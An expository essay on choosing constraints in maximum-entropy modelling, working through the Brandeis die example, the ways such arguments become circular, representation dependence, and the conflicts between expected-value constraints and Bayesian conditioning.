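# Choosing the constraints in maximum-entropy modelling

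## What maximum entropy does and what it leaves to the modeller

The maximum-entropy method turns a few known averages into a full probability distribution. A physicist may know the mean energy of a gas but nothing about its individual molecules, or a gambler may know the average score of a suspicious die and want the odds for each face. Countless distributions match such an average, and the method picks the one with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed this as a general rule of inference in 1957, building on Gibbs's statistical mechanics and Shannon's information theory, and physicists, engineers and statisticians soon adopted it.

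The averages are an input. Two people who start from the same data and choose different averages will get different distributions, and both will have followed the method correctly.

### States, entropy and constraints

A state $x$ is one complete possibility: a face of a die, or an arrangement of every molecule in a box. A probability distribution $p$ gives each state a number $p(x) \ge 0$, and the numbers sum to 1. For a finite set of states, Shannon's entropy is

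$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x).$$

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. A distribution that puts all its probability on one state has entropy zero. The uniform distribution over $n$ states has the largest possible entropy, $\log n$, so a fair die has $\log 6 \approx 1.792$ nats and any loaded die has less.

A statistic (in machine learning, a feature) is a function $f(x)$ of the state, such as the number of spots on the face of a die. A constraint requires the model's average of the statistic, $\sum_x p(x) f(x)$, to equal a given value $F$. This value is usually the statistic's average in the sample, and the rule that the model should match it needs a separate justification.

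A single constraint usually leaves many distributions possible. A distribution over the six faces of a die has six unknown probabilities. Normalisation and a given mean supply two equations, which leaves a four-dimensional set of candidates. Jaynes (1957), in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, proposed taking the candidate with the highest entropy, arguing that it is "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". Any other candidate has lower entropy and so, in this view, favours some states more than the averages justify.

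A counting argument also supports the proposal, so it rests less on an appeal to modesty. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, imagined repeating an experiment $M$ times and counted the sequences of results that share a given set of frequencies. The count is a multinomial coefficient, and for large $M$ its logarithm divided by $M$ tends to the entropy of those frequencies. Frequencies with entropy $H$ therefore arise from more sequences than frequencies with a lower entropy $H'$, by a factor that grows like $e^{M(H-H')}$. For large $M$, almost all sequences with the required averages have frequencies close to the maximum-entropy distribution.

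The statistician Cosma Shalizi accepts the counting but rejects the larger claim. *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* (Shalizi, 2006) argues that the method works, in special circumstances, as a shortcut for an exact probability calculation. In that calculation, one draws a very large sample from a uniform distribution, discards it unless it has the required averages, and looks at the frequencies in the samples that remain. On this reading, no law of reasoning obliges anyone to maximise entropy in other circumstances. The two views agree on the distribution the method produces but disagree about when to use it.

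### Where the exponential form comes from

Suppose there are $K$ statistics $f_1,\dots,f_K$ with required averages $F_1,\dots,F_K$. The task is to maximise $H(p)$ subject to those $K$ constraints and to $\sum_x p(x) = 1$. Lagrange's technique attaches an unknown number, a multiplier, to each condition and looks for a stationary point of

$$-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x) + \lambda_0\Big(\sum_x p(x) - 1\Big) + \sum_{k}\lambda_k\Big(\sum_x p(x) f_k(x) - F_k\Big).$$

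Differentiate with respect to the probability of one particular state and set the result to zero:

$$-\log p(x) - 1 + \lambda_0 + \sum_k \lambda_k f_k(x) = 0.$$

Solving for $p(x)$ gives a factor $e^{\lambda_0 - 1}$, the same for every state, times an exponential in the statistics. Normalisation fixes the common factor, and so

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{Z(\lambda)}\exp\Big(\sum_k \lambda_k f_k(x)\Big), \qquad Z(\lambda) = \sum_x \exp\Big(\sum_k \lambda_k f_k(x)\Big).$$

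Physicists call $Z$ the partition function, and many of them write the multipliers with a minus sign. Differentiating $\log Z$ with respect to $\lambda_k$ yields exactly the model's average of $f_k$, so the constraints become $K$ equations in $K$ unknowns:

$$\frac{\partial \log Z}{\partial \lambda_k} = F_k.$$

These equations usually have to be solved by computer. Sometimes they have no solution because no distribution can meet the constraint, as with a six-sided die required to average seven spots. An average of exactly six requires a die that always shows six, and the formula reaches that distribution only in the limit of an infinite multiplier.

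As the multipliers vary, the formula produces an exponential family of distributions. The statistics determine the family, and the values $F_k$ only select a member of it. Choosing the statistics therefore settles much of what a maximum-entropy model can look like before any of the values are known.

The statistic can be more complicated than a count of spots. In an example from *Prior Probabilities*, an impurity atom sits at one of many sites $x$ along a crystal, and X-ray experiments have given an average of 0.3 for $\cos(kx)$. Jaynes found a multiplier of 0.63 and used the resulting distribution to predict an average of 0.48 for $\sin^2(kx)$. Without the constraint, the prediction would have been 0.50, so the X-ray measurement barely changes it. If the measured average had been 0.95, the prediction would have dropped to 0.09.

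### Reference measures other than the uniform one

The derivation so far treats every state alike, which is sometimes wrong. For example, the total of two fair dice has eleven states, 2 to 12. Maximising entropy with no constraint gives each total a probability of 1/11. But the totals come from 36 equally likely pairs, so the probability should be 1/36 for a total of 2 and 6/36 for a total of 7.

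A reference measure $m(x)$ carries this kind of knowledge. It is the distribution that the method returns when nothing is constrained. The quantity to minimise is now the divergence of $p$ from $m$ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or relative entropy),

$$D(p\,\|\,m) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{m(x)},$$

which is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. The Lagrange calculation goes through with $\log p(x) - \log m(x)$ in place of $\log p(x)$, and the answer picks up one factor:

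$$p(x) = \frac{m(x)}{Z(\lambda)}\exp\Big(\sum_k \lambda_k f_k(x)\Big), \qquad Z(\lambda) = \sum_x m(x)\exp\Big(\sum_k \lambda_k f_k(x)\Big).$$

When $m$ is uniform, $D(p\,\|\,m)$ equals a constant minus $H(p)$, so minimising the divergence maximises the entropy. Balsubramani (2024), in *Entropy, concentration, and learning*, calls $m$ the carrier measure, identifies it with a Bayesian prior, and describes it as "a free and arbitrary choice" that philosophy and the practical situation dictate.

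For continuous quantities, the modeller must choose a variable before "the uniform distribution" has a meaning. For example, a distribution that is uniform in the length of a cube's side is not uniform in its volume. Jaynes conceded that the method needs a further principle in the continuous case.

### Fitting the multipliers is maximum likelihood

Statisticians reach the same equations by another road. Given observations $x_1,\dots,x_N$, the maximum-likelihood method chooses the member of a family that makes those observations most probable. For an exponential family, the log-likelihood per observation is

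$$\ell(\lambda) = \sum_k \lambda_k \bar f_k - \log Z(\lambda) + \text{constant},$$

where $\bar f_k$ is the sample average of $f_k$ and the constant collects the terms in $m$, which do not depend on the multipliers. The derivative with respect to $\lambda_k$ is $\bar f_k - \partial \log Z/\partial\lambda_k$. It vanishes exactly when the model's average equals the sample average. The second derivatives of $\log Z$ are the variances and covariances of the statistics, so $\log Z$ is convex and the stationary point is a maximum.

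If the required values $F_k$ are sample averages, maximum entropy selects the same distribution as maximum likelihood does within the family defined by the chosen statistics. This equivalence lends the method some support, but distributions outside that family may fit the data far better.

The observed frequencies always fit the data best. As Shalizi points out, an analyst who constrains the frequency of every state gets the observed frequencies back. An analyst who constrains fewer statistics assumes that they are sufficient, meaning that they contain all the information in the data about the distribution, and so rules out every model in which they are not. This assumption may be a good one, but it does not follow from the data.

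### The gap between model and data is a gap in entropy

Let $p$ be the maximum-entropy model for some constraints, with a uniform reference measure, and let $q$ be any other distribution that meets the same constraints. The observed frequencies are such a $q$ whenever the constraint values are sample averages. Then

$$D(q\,\|\,p) = H(p) - H(q).$$

The proof starts from the definition $D(q\,\|\,p) = -H(q) - \sum_x q(x)\log p(x)$. Because $p$ has the exponential form, $\log p(x) = \sum_k\lambda_k f_k(x) - \log Z$. Since $q$ meets the constraints, the average of $\log p(x)$ under $q$ is $\sum_k \lambda_k F_k - \log Z$. The average under $p$ is the same, because $p$ also meets the constraints, and it equals $-H(p)$ by the definition of entropy. Substituting $-H(p)$ for the sum in the first equation gives the identity $D(q\,\|\,p) = H(p) - H(q)$.

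Lagrange's method finds stationary points but does not by itself guarantee a maximum, so the derivation of the exponential form must also show that $p$ maximises entropy. The divergence between $q$ and $p$ is never negative and is zero only when they are equal, so every other $q$ that meets the constraints has lower entropy than $p$.

The identity also gives a way to score a model with little computation. The entropy of the observed frequencies does not depend on the choice of statistics, so statistics that give a model with lower entropy give one closer to the data. The minimax-entropy principle for selecting statistics starts from this fact. With a general reference measure $m$, the same steps give $D(q\,\|\,p) = D(q\,\|\,m) - D(p\,\|\,m)$.

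### A die with mean 4.5

Jaynes set the standard example in lectures at Brandeis University in 1962, and van Enk (2014) quotes his wording in *The Brandeis Dice Problem & Statistical Mechanics*. Someone has tossed a die a very large number of times and reports only that the average was 4.5 spots, whereas a fair die would average 3.5. The problem is to assign a probability to each face on the next toss. It is a puzzle because nobody recorded how often each face came up, as stated in teaching slides from CWI, the Dutch research institute for mathematics and computer science.

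Suppose somebody did record the results, and faces 1 to 5 each came up in a tenth of the tosses and face 6 in half of them. The mean is $0.1 \times (1+2+3+4+5) + 0.5 \times 6 = 4.5$, as in Jaynes's problem. Jaynes's reader had only the mean to use as a constraint, but the analyst can choose between the mean and the frequencies of the faces.

One option is to constrain the mean to 4.5. The statistic is then $f(x) = x$, and the model's probabilities are proportional to $e^{\lambda x}$. Solving for the multiplier gives $\lambda \approx 0.371$, which makes each face about 1.449 times as probable as the face with one fewer spot.

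The modeller could instead constrain the frequency of six to be 0.5. The statistic is then 1 for face 6 and 0 for the other faces. Because faces 1 to 5 have the same statistic, the model must give them equal probability, which is 0.1 each. The multiplier is $\log 5 \approx 1.609$.

| Face | Observed frequency | Model with the mean constrained | Model with the frequency of six constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
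| 1 | 0.1 | 0.054 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.079 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.114 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.165 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.240 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.347 | 0.5 |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.498 | 1.614 | 1.498 |

Constraining the frequency of six reproduces the observed frequencies exactly. Constraining the mean gives probabilities that rise smoothly from one to six, with more than double the observed frequency of fives and far too few sixes. The two columns differ only in the statistic constrained.

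By the entropy identity, the observed frequencies diverge from the mean-constrained model by $1.614 - 1.498 = 0.116$ nats per toss. Over 100 tosses with these frequencies, the divergence adds up to 11.6 nats, so the record is about $e^{11.6}$, or roughly 100,000, times more probable under the model that constrains the frequency of six.

The counting argument has the same exponent but favours the ramp. Among sequences of 100 tosses that average 4.5, those with frequencies close to the ramp outnumber those with the observed frequencies by a factor of the same order. The die still produced the rarer kind of sequence because it does not make all sequences with that average equally likely. Jaynes allowed for this. He argued that the maximum-entropy distribution is overwhelmingly the most likely to be observed if the analysis includes every constraint that operates in the experiment, and that a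 persistent misfit is evidence of a constraint the analyst has missed.

How much a statistic changes a model depends on the constraints already in it. If the model is constrained only by the mean, adding the frequency of six lowers the entropy from 1.614 to 1.498 nats. Adding the mean to a model constrained only by the frequency of six changes nothing, because that model already has a mean of 4.5 and the new multiplier is zero. Both effects follow from general results in *Prior Probabilities*. An extra constraint can never raise the maximum entropy, and a redundant one drops out of the equations.

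### What the modeller supplied

In MIT's *Principle of Maximum Entropy*, a chapter of course notes, setting up the problem comes before any maximising. For the die, the modeller brought four things to the calculation:

- The states, which were the six faces. Other choices were open. Van Enk maximised entropy over the die's possible sets of six underlying chances instead of over its faces, kept the mean at 4.5 and a uniform measure, and got 0.380 for a six where Jaynes has 0.347. Williamson (2023), in *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?*, reports the standing charge that such choices can be arbitrary and still affect the inferences.
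- The reference measure, which gave each face the same weight. With no constraint the method would have returned a fair die.
- The statistics: the number of spots in one model, and whether the face is a six in the other.
- The values, 4.5 and 0.5, both computed from the same record of tosses.

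## How to tell whether a maximum-entropy argument is circular

Loukas and Chung (2022) observe in *Entropy-based Characterization of Modeling Constraints* that most data scientists use maximum entropy to justify a model they have already chosen from experience, prior knowledge or computational convenience. But if they can choose freely which statistics to constrain, every distribution has maximum-entropy form, so having that form does not justify choosing one model over another.

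### Any distribution can be a maximum-entropy distribution

Let $p$ be any distribution on a finite set of states, with $p(x) > 0$ for every state. Suppose we constrain a single statistic, $f(x) = \log p(x)$, to have the same average as under $p$, which is $-H(p)$. Then $p$ meets the constraint and has the exponential form, with a multiplier of 1 and $Z = 1$. The entropy identity shows that every other distribution that meets the constraint has lower entropy, so the method returns $p$.

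The proof assumes only that $p$ is positive everywhere. If some states have zero probability, the modeller can drop them and repeat the argument. The proof also works for any other reference measure $m$ that is positive everywhere, with $\log(p/m)$ replacing $\log p$.

The loaded die that shows a six in half its tosses is an example of this construction. For this die, $\log p$ is $-2.303$ for faces 1 to 5 and $-0.693$ for a six. Because $\log p takes only these two values, constraining the frequency of six is the same as constraining the average of $\log p$, so the maximum-entropy distribution had to reproduce the record exactly.

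The frequency of six can still be a good statistic. Someone who suspected before the first toss that the die favoured six, and constrained only that frequency, risked being wrong, because the model also requires the other five faces to be equally common. Choosing the statistic from the finished record carries no such risk. The formula and the fit are the same either way, so a reader has to know how the statistic was chosen.

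"This distribution has maximum-entropy form" therefore says nothing about a single distribution until something other than that distribution restricts the statistics.

### Claims about form and claims about content

Shalizi notes in *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* that constraining the average of a density's logarithm recovers that density, but generally not the right family of distributions. Varying the required average produces only distributions proportional to $p(x)^\lambda$.

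Suppose some measurements follow a normal distribution with mean 3 and variance 1. Constraining the average of $\log p$ then amounts to constraining the average squared distance from 3, which is 1. A second batch also has variance 1 but has mean 5, so its average squared distance from 3 is $1 + 2^2 = 5$. Constraining that average to 5 gives a normal distribution with mean 3 and variance 5, which is centred in the wrong place and far too wide. Constraining the averages of $x$ and $x^2$ instead would fit both batches. For some families, no finite list of statistics is enough, as with Cauchy distributions (bell-shaped, with very heavy tails) that differ only in where they are centred.

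It helps to separate the claim about form, that a distribution is exponential in some summary of the state, from the claim about content, that the summary is a particular one, such as energy or the number of spots. For a single distribution, the claim about form is empty. It gains substance when someone says that the same short list of statistics works for many distributions, with only the multipliers changing. For example, a die has five free probabilities, and the models that constrain the average number of spots form a single curve in that five-dimensional set, so nearly every conceivable die lies off the curve.

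A small physical system in contact with a much larger environment shows how the two claims can have different sources. In the derivation Shalizi gives, the probability of a state of the system is proportional to the number of ways the environment can hold the remaining energy. Because the system is small, the logarithm of that number falls almost linearly as the system's energy rises, which gives the distribution its exponential form. We know from physics that energy is the quantity to count. A contributor to *The Principle of Maximum Entropy*, an online discussion thread, also says that the choice of average energy as the correct statistic comes from an external physical theory, not from the entropy principle.

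### Three kinds of circularity

An argument is *circular by form* if its conclusion would hold for any distribution. For example, a linguist might report that the word frequencies in a novel maximise entropy, given the average of their logarithms, but this would also be true of any other text, including a telephone directory.

A maximum-entropy argument is *circular by data* if its constraint values come from the quantities it predicts. For example, an analyst might set the frequency of six to 0.5 because half the recorded die tosses were sixes, then claim that the model correctly predicts the number of sixes in the same record. Ecologists have argued over whether a well-known prediction of species' abundances from plant traits has this fault.

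A maximum-entropy argument is *circular by concept* if the constrained statistics already encode the concept to be explained. For example, suppose a researcher asks whether animal photographs fall naturally into cats and dogs, and constrains the average output of a cat detector. The model separates the cats, but the person who built the detector already had the concept of a cat. This is the fault to watch for in arguments that natural abstractions (the summaries that very different observers would supposedly all arrive at) have maximum-entropy form.

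These faults need different remedies. Testing on fresh data will show whether an analyst computed the values from the answer, but it won't reveal the problem with the cat detector, which will still separate cats from dogs in new photographs. To avoid that problem, the researcher has to build the statistics without using the concept. Fixing the statistics in advance removes circularity by form, but their values could still have been computed from the answer.

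Circularity by data is also a matter of degree. If Jaynes's average of 4.5 comes from the same record that the model is meant to explain, then matching that average is not evidence for the model. Its prediction for fives could still be wrong, and for the loaded die it was wrong by a factor of more than two.

### An audit in five questions

1. Who chose the states? Splitting one state into several gives it more weight under a uniform measure. An analyst who has already seen the results can use this to move the answer.
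2. Who chose the reference measure? Setting $m = p$ and constraining nothing also returns $p$, so the whole conclusion can sit in the reference measure. The check is to remove every constraint and see how much of the prediction survives.
3. Who chose the statistics, and what had they already seen? If they had seen the distribution, the argument may be circular by form. If they built the statistics with the target concept in hand, it may be circular by concept.
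4. Who supplied the values? Jos Uffink (1996), in *The Constraint Rule of the Maximum Entropy Principle*, points out that data become constraints only through a rule, and that other rules than the usual one lead to very different probabilities. It also matters whether the values come from the record the model is meant to predict.
5. Could the prediction have failed? Somebody should be able to name a possible result, consistent with the constraints, that would have counted against the model.

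Values from different sources can also contradict each other, which cannot happen when all the averages are computed from a single record. *The Principle of Maximum Entropy* gives a hypothetical example in which a die has an average of 4.5 and 40 of 100 tosses are then found to have come up 1 or 2, and it suggests using both statistics together. No die can satisfy both, because if 40% of tosses are 2 or below, the average is at most $0.4 \times 2 + 0.6 \times 6 = 4.4$.

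Here is the audit for two models of the loaded die.

| Question | Average number of spots constrained | Average of $\log p$ constrained, with $p$ read from the record |
|---|---|---|
| States | Six faces | Six faces |
| Reference measure | Uniform | Uniform |
| Statistic | Fixed before the tosses | Computed from the tosses |
| Value | Computed from the tosses | Computed from the tosses |
| Could it have failed? | Yes, and it did | No |

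Loukas and Chung show how to quantify the last row. They consider every set of frequencies that meets the constraints and weight each set by the number of samples of size $N$ that produce it. Under this weighting, for large $N$, $2N$ times the gap between the maximum entropy and the entropy of a set follows a chi-squared distribution. Its degrees of freedom are the number of states minus the number of independent constraints, counting normalisation as a constraint.

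Constraining the average number of spots leaves $6 - 2 = 4$ degrees of freedom, so a typical value is about 4. The entropy gap for the loaded die was 0.116 nats, so 100 tosses give $2 \times 100 \times 0.116 \approx 23$. If the large-sample formula holds at 100 tosses, a value that high occurs less than once in 8,000 cases.

The model that constrains the average of $\log p$ scores exactly zero on the same test, also with four nominal degrees of freedom. This score is less impressive than it looks, because the degrees of freedom are calculated from the number of constraints, without adjusting for the analyst's freedom in choosing them. Constraining all six frequencies would at least have made that freedom visible, since no degrees of freedom would have remained.

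### Jaynes's reply

Jaynes would probably have accepted the $\log p$ construction without alarm. In his view a probability distribution describes someone's incomplete information about the world and is not itself a feature of the world. Jaynes (1993), in *Inferential Scattering*, went further and held that asking what information a distribution contains is the same as asking which constraints it maximises entropy for. On that reading the construction is just the general answer to his question. A person who really knew the average of $\log p$, and nothing else, ought to adopt $p$. (It is hard to see how anyone could come to know that without knowing $p$ first.)

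In *Probability Theory*, Jaynes (1996) makes a strong case that maximum entropy is "nonspeculative", because it uses no hypotheses beyond the list of possible states and the evidence in the data. A Bayesian model usually adds assumptions that go beyond the data, which improve the results if they are true and damage them if they are false. Jaynes recommended maximum entropy as the safest tool for someone who knows little beyond the raw data.

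Jaynes wrote in 1957 that maximum-entropy results are the best estimates available from the given information "whether or not the results agree with experiment". He took a persistent mismatch between predictions and data as a sign that a constraint was missing. For Rudolf Wolf's long record of die throws, he looked for the missing constraints in the die's physical shape.

Some critics complained that maximising entropy again after each new piece of information was no better than consulting a crystal ball. Jaynes answered with the example of the quart of water he boiled each morning for coffee. An exact treatment would follow every molecule of water, pot and burner, whereas the maximum-entropy treatment uses only the amount of heat delivered. The maximum-entropy treatment spreads probability over about $e^{6.5\times 10^{25}}$ times as many microscopic states as the exact one. Yet both give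 the same final energy, and Jaynes expected them to agree on everything an experimenter could reproduce.

His reason was that the microscopic details differ every time. The pot never sits in the same place to atomic accuracy, and the electricity supply never delivers exactly the same voltage. A result that comes out the same every time can depend only on what stays the same, which here is the heat.

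The closest Jaynes comes to a rule for choosing statistics is to constrain whatever stays the same between repetitions. This works for the kettle because, as he says, all experience shows that the reproducible properties of hot water depend only on its present temperature. So physicists chose the statistic from experience. The rule doesn't help choose a statistic for the die, because the frequency of every face stays the same from one long run to the next, and so does the average of any function of the faces. An analyst who constrained all of them would just get the recorded frequencies back.

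The search for missing constraints has a related weakness. Some constraint can always repair the model, because constraining the mean of $\log p$ does. Finding such a constraint is therefore not evidence that it is the right one, unless the new statistic has independent support or the repaired model predicts data that were not used to choose it.

Jaynes criticised conventional statisticians because their methods force them to "choose a statistic" from intuition. Anyone who has a full data set and must decide which averages to constrain faces the same problem. He also warned that a false premise built into a model and never questioned survives any amount of new data. For example, a maximum-entropy model that constrains only the average would not change after a million more tosses with an average of 4.5.

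Caticha (2012), who defends the method, distinguishes four epistemically different types of constraint in *Entropic Inference* and attributes the method's failures and paradoxes to people confusing them.

### The physicist's averages and the analyst's sample

Jaynes's reply assumes that the averages are given. In the same online thread, another contributor defends the method on this ground, arguing that the mean is a premise and that maximum entropy gives the correct distribution for someone who knows it. The first contributor answers that in practice people start from a data set of outcomes and want to model it, so they never know any statistic of the true distribution with complete confidence.

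Shalizi generalizes this into a contrast between physicists and data analysts. A physicist doing statistical mechanics has measurements of a few large-scale quantities but none of individual molecules, while a data analyst has a measurement for every item in the sample. They would be in the same position only if the physicist had measurements of individual molecules, or if the analyst were allowed to see only certain summaries of the sample.

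If the observations are independent, the analyst can ignore their order and keep only the frequency of each outcome. Reducing the frequencies further to averages assumes that those averages are sufficient statistics. Jaynes counted it in the method's favour that maximum entropy gives the only model for which the constraints would have been sufficient statistics. Using that model is a sensible way for a physicist who has only the constraints to avoid inventing detail, but an analyst who has the full record is making a hypothesis about the source of the data and can test it against that record.

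*Bayesian Inference and the Principle of Maximum Entropy* (2024) formally separates information about expected values from direct observations. Information about expected values restricts the prior probabilities, either exactly or within some tolerance, while observations enter through Bayes' theorem. An analyst who turns a sample into a few exact constraints is using observations to restrict the prior and treating the sample averages as if they had no error.

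## Before choosing statistics: states, reference measure and constraint rule

Before using a sample average as a constraint, the modeller must list the possible states, give each a weight and adopt a rule for turning data into expected values. Any of these steps can change the answer as much as the choice of statistic.

### Splitting and merging states

With no constraint, the probability assigned to a six depends on how the die's states are defined. Jaynes used six states, one for each face. Recording how the die looks from above gives nine, because the two, three and six each have two orientations. The long rows of a six, for example, can run north–south or east–west. The one, four and five look the same after a quarter turn, so they have one state each. The uniform distribution over these nine states gives a six a probability of 2/9 instead of 1/6. If the other faces are merged so that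 the only states are "six" and "not six", a six gets 1/2.

Adding a constraint does not remove the difference. Both models below have an average of 4.5 and a uniform reference measure.

| Face | Six states | Nine states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.054 | 0.041 |
| 2 | 0.079 | 0.113 |
| 3 | 0.114 | 0.158 |
| 4 | 0.165 | 0.110 |
| 5 | 0.240 | 0.153 |
| 6 | 0.347 | 0.426 |

Suppose that face $x$ splits into $n(x)$ finer states. These states have the same number of spots, so they are equally probable, and together they give face $x$ a probability of $n(x)e^{\lambda x}/Z$. This is the formula for six states with a reference measure proportional to $n(x)$. Splitting the faces unevenly is therefore the same as changing the reference measure, and the modeller can undo it by giving each of the two orientations of a six half the reference weight of an unsplit face. An even split leaves the face probabilities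 unchanged, as when recording a coin flip with each toss doubles every $n(x)$.

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld proved in *Entropy and Uncertainty* (1986) that the maximum-entropy answer can depend on the list of possibilities even when the same constraints hold for every list. In his die example, as van Enk reports it, the observer also records the one or two other sides that are visible after the toss. Van Enk adds that statistical mechanics avoids this problem because quantum mechanics determines how to count the states of a gas; no comparable theory does this for a die.

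### Representation independence

A method that gives the same answers under every equivalent description of a situation would be convenient. The main result of *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* (2004), by Joseph Halpern and Daphne Koller, is that if such a method also ignores irrelevant information, it can conclude essentially nothing beyond what follows logically from the information supplied.

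If a ball's colour is unknown, the uniform distribution gives red a probability of 1/2 when the states are "red" and "not red", but 1/3 when they are "red", "blue" and "green". A method required to give the same answer under both descriptions could establish only that the probability lies between 0 and 1. Halpern and Koller also showed that full representation independence is incompatible with even a weak default assumption that unrelated things are independent. The problem therefore affects every method that goes beyond logic, and maximum entropy is the best-known case. As a compromise, they propose requiring the same answer only under a limited class of redescriptions, and they use relative entropy to build methods that meet this requirement.

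In *What You See Is What You Get* (2014), the logician Jeff Paris rejects the charge that maximum entropy is language dependent, calling it a misunderstanding. If the modeller adds vocabulary that the constraints do not mention, the old probabilities stay the same. In *Common sense and maximum entropy* (1998), Paris builds on earlier proofs that maximum entropy is the only inference process that obeys certain common-sense principles. He argues that a single principle is enough to characterise it, but concedes that the setting is rather narrow.

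The coloured ball shows how this defence works. If we ask only whether the ball is red, red has probability 1/2. If we also ask whether it is blue, there are four combinations, two of them red, so red still has probability 1/2. The probability falls to 1/3 only when we add that a ball cannot be both red and blue, which removes one of the two red combinations. The description that gives 1/3 therefore includes extra information.

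I find no conflict between this defence and Halpern and Koller's theorem, because Paris allows fewer changes of description.

The modeller still has to decide which alternatives are mutually exclusive. For the die, this means deciding whether a six in two different orientations counts as one outcome or two.

### Turning an average into an expected value

The usual constraint rule sets the expected value of a statistic equal to its sample average, and Uffink asks what justifies it.

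Jaynes offered a justification in 1978, which Caticha reconstructs, based on the equivalence with maximum likelihood. Within the exponential family built from $f$, the multiplier that makes the data most probable also makes the expected value of $f$ equal its sample average.

Uffink judges the argument unsatisfactory, and it has a gap because it assumes the family of distributions. The same reasoning would justify matching the average square, the average cube or any other sample statistic, so it is no reason to match one average and leave the others unconstrained.

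Caticha finds a second gap. A Bayesian who accepts the family still has a prior $\pi(\lambda)$ for the multiplier, and Jaynes left it out. With $N$ independent observations, the most probable multiplier satisfies

$$\langle f\rangle = \bar f + \frac{1}{N}\frac{d\log \pi(\lambda)}{d\lambda},$$

where $\langle f\rangle$ is the expected value and $\bar f$ the sample average. The last term vanishes as $N$ grows, but it can be large for small samples. Suppose a die comes up six on its only toss. The usual rule sets the expected value to 6 and makes another six certain. With a normal prior for $\lambda$, centred on zero with standard deviation 0.5, the expected value is about 4.5.

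An analyst could instead require only that the expected value lie within some distance of the sample average. Maximum entropy then gives the permitted value closest to a fair die's expected value. Here are four rules applied to ten tosses that average 4.5.

| Rule | Expected number of spots | Probability of a six |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the sample average | 4.5 | 0.347 |
| Most probable value under the normal prior above | 4.37 | 0.320 |
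| Within 0.5 of the sample average | 4.0 | 0.247 |
| Within 1.1 of the sample average | 3.5 | 0.167 |

The two tolerances are roughly one and two standard errors for a fair die, and both are common choices in statistics. After a thousand tosses with the same average, the first two rules would differ by less than 0.002 spots.

The last step of Uffink's argument concerns Bayesian conditioning, the rule that someone who learns that an event $E$ has happened should move to the probabilities conditional on $E$. He shows that whether maximum entropy conflicts with conditioning depends crucially on the constraint rule. One rule avoids any conflict. If the data establish that $E$ happened, impose the constraint $p(E)=1$. For every distribution that meets it,

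$$D(p\,\|\,m) = D\big(p\,\|\,m(\cdot\mid E)\big) - \log m(E).$$

The second term does not depend on $p$, and the first is zero when $p$ equals the conditional distribution $m(\cdot\mid E)$. Minimising relative entropy therefore gives the same distribution as conditioning on $E$. Seidenfeld proved this kind of equivalence for uniform priors and constraints that make events certain or impossible, and showed that it does not extend to constraints on averages.

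### How expected-value constraints conflict with conditioning

Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony found the conflict in *Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory* (1971). A three-sided die with faces 1, 2 and 3 is enough to show it. Someone who knows nothing about the die gives each face 1/3. If this person then learns the expected number of spots, maximum entropy gives face 2 the probability

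$$p(2\mid\lambda) = \frac{e^{2\lambda}}{e^{\lambda}+e^{2\lambda}+e^{3\lambda}} = \frac{1}{1+2\cosh\lambda}.$$

Because $\cosh\lambda$ is at least 1, this is at most 1/3, and it equals 1/3 only when $\lambda=0$.

Under the rules of probability, a person's current probability for face 2 must equal the average of the probabilities they might adopt after learning the expected number of spots, weighted by how likely they think each value is. None of those probabilities exceeds 1/3, so their average can equal 1/3 only if all the weight falls on $\lambda=0$, where the expected number is exactly 2. The person who claimed to know nothing must therefore have been certain of that value from the start. Someone who instead thought 1.5 and 2.5 equally likely would have to give face 2 a probability of 0.268 before learning which was right.

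Seidenfeld extended the objection to predictions from data. Suppose the tosses of an ordinary die are exchangeable, meaning that their order is irrelevant, so a three followed by a six is as probable as a six followed by a three. If the first toss is a three, the usual rule gives a six on the next toss a probability of 0.103, but if the first toss is a six, the rule makes a three impossible. The two sequences should be equally probable, but their probabilities are $1/6\times 0.103\approx 0.017$ and zero. Jaynes meant the rule for very large samples, where the conflict is less obvious. Seidenfeld's theorem still shows that no exchangeable Bayesian model reproduces the rule's predictions when the analyst reads the constraints as Jaynes did for the dice problem.

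Another of Seidenfeld's results concerns news about odds. Suppose a parcel is in warehouse $A$ or $B$ with a combined probability $s$, and is otherwise lost. A clerk now reports new odds between $A$ and $B$. Let $t$ be the updated probability that it is in either warehouse, and let $d$ be the divergence of the new split between the warehouses from the old one. The quantity to minimise is

$$t\log\frac{t}{s}+(1-t)\log\frac{1-t}{1-s}+t\,d,$$

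and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{t}{1-t}=e^{-d}\,\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

Any change in the split makes $d$ positive and so lowers $t$. If each warehouse started at 1/4, odds of three to one reduce the probability that the parcel is in either from 0.5 to 0.467, whichever warehouse the odds favour. Anyone waiting for the clerk's report would therefore know in advance that it would raise the probability that the parcel is lost.

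Gaifman and Vasudevan (2012), in *Deceptive updating and minimal information methods*, call this kind of updating deceptive. They also offer an interpretation of Jaynes under which his own use of the method avoids the incoherence. According to van Enk, the philosopher Brian Skyrms argued instead that maximising entropy is a different operation from updating on evidence, so there is no reason to expect the two to agree. This argument removes the inconsistency, but it leaves an analyst who wants to update on evidence without a reason to use the method.

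### Caticha's reply

Caticha locates the mistake in the first step of Friedman and Shimony's argument. He sorts constraints by whether the modeller knows that a statistic is relevant and whether they know its expected value.

| | Expected value known | Expected value unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Statistic known to be relevant | Type A: impose the constraint | Type B: use the exponential family and estimate the multiplier |
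| Relevance unknown | Type C: impose it, with no guarantee of good predictions | Type D: impose nothing |

Someone who knows nothing about the three-sided die is in type D and should maximise entropy with no constraint beyond normalisation. Averaging over the unknown expected number of spots treats the case as type B, which assumes without justification that the number of spots is what matters. Caticha shows this by relabelling the faces, so that 1 counts as 2, 2 as 3, and 3 as 1. Averaging then lowers the probability of face 1 instead of face 2, although nobody has learned anything about the die.

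If the number of spots is the relevant statistic, Caticha accepts that face 2 should have a starting probability below 1/3. This seems right, and it means that a person who intends to constrain the mean, whatever its value turns out to be, already holds an opinion about the die. A uniform starting distribution misstates that opinion.

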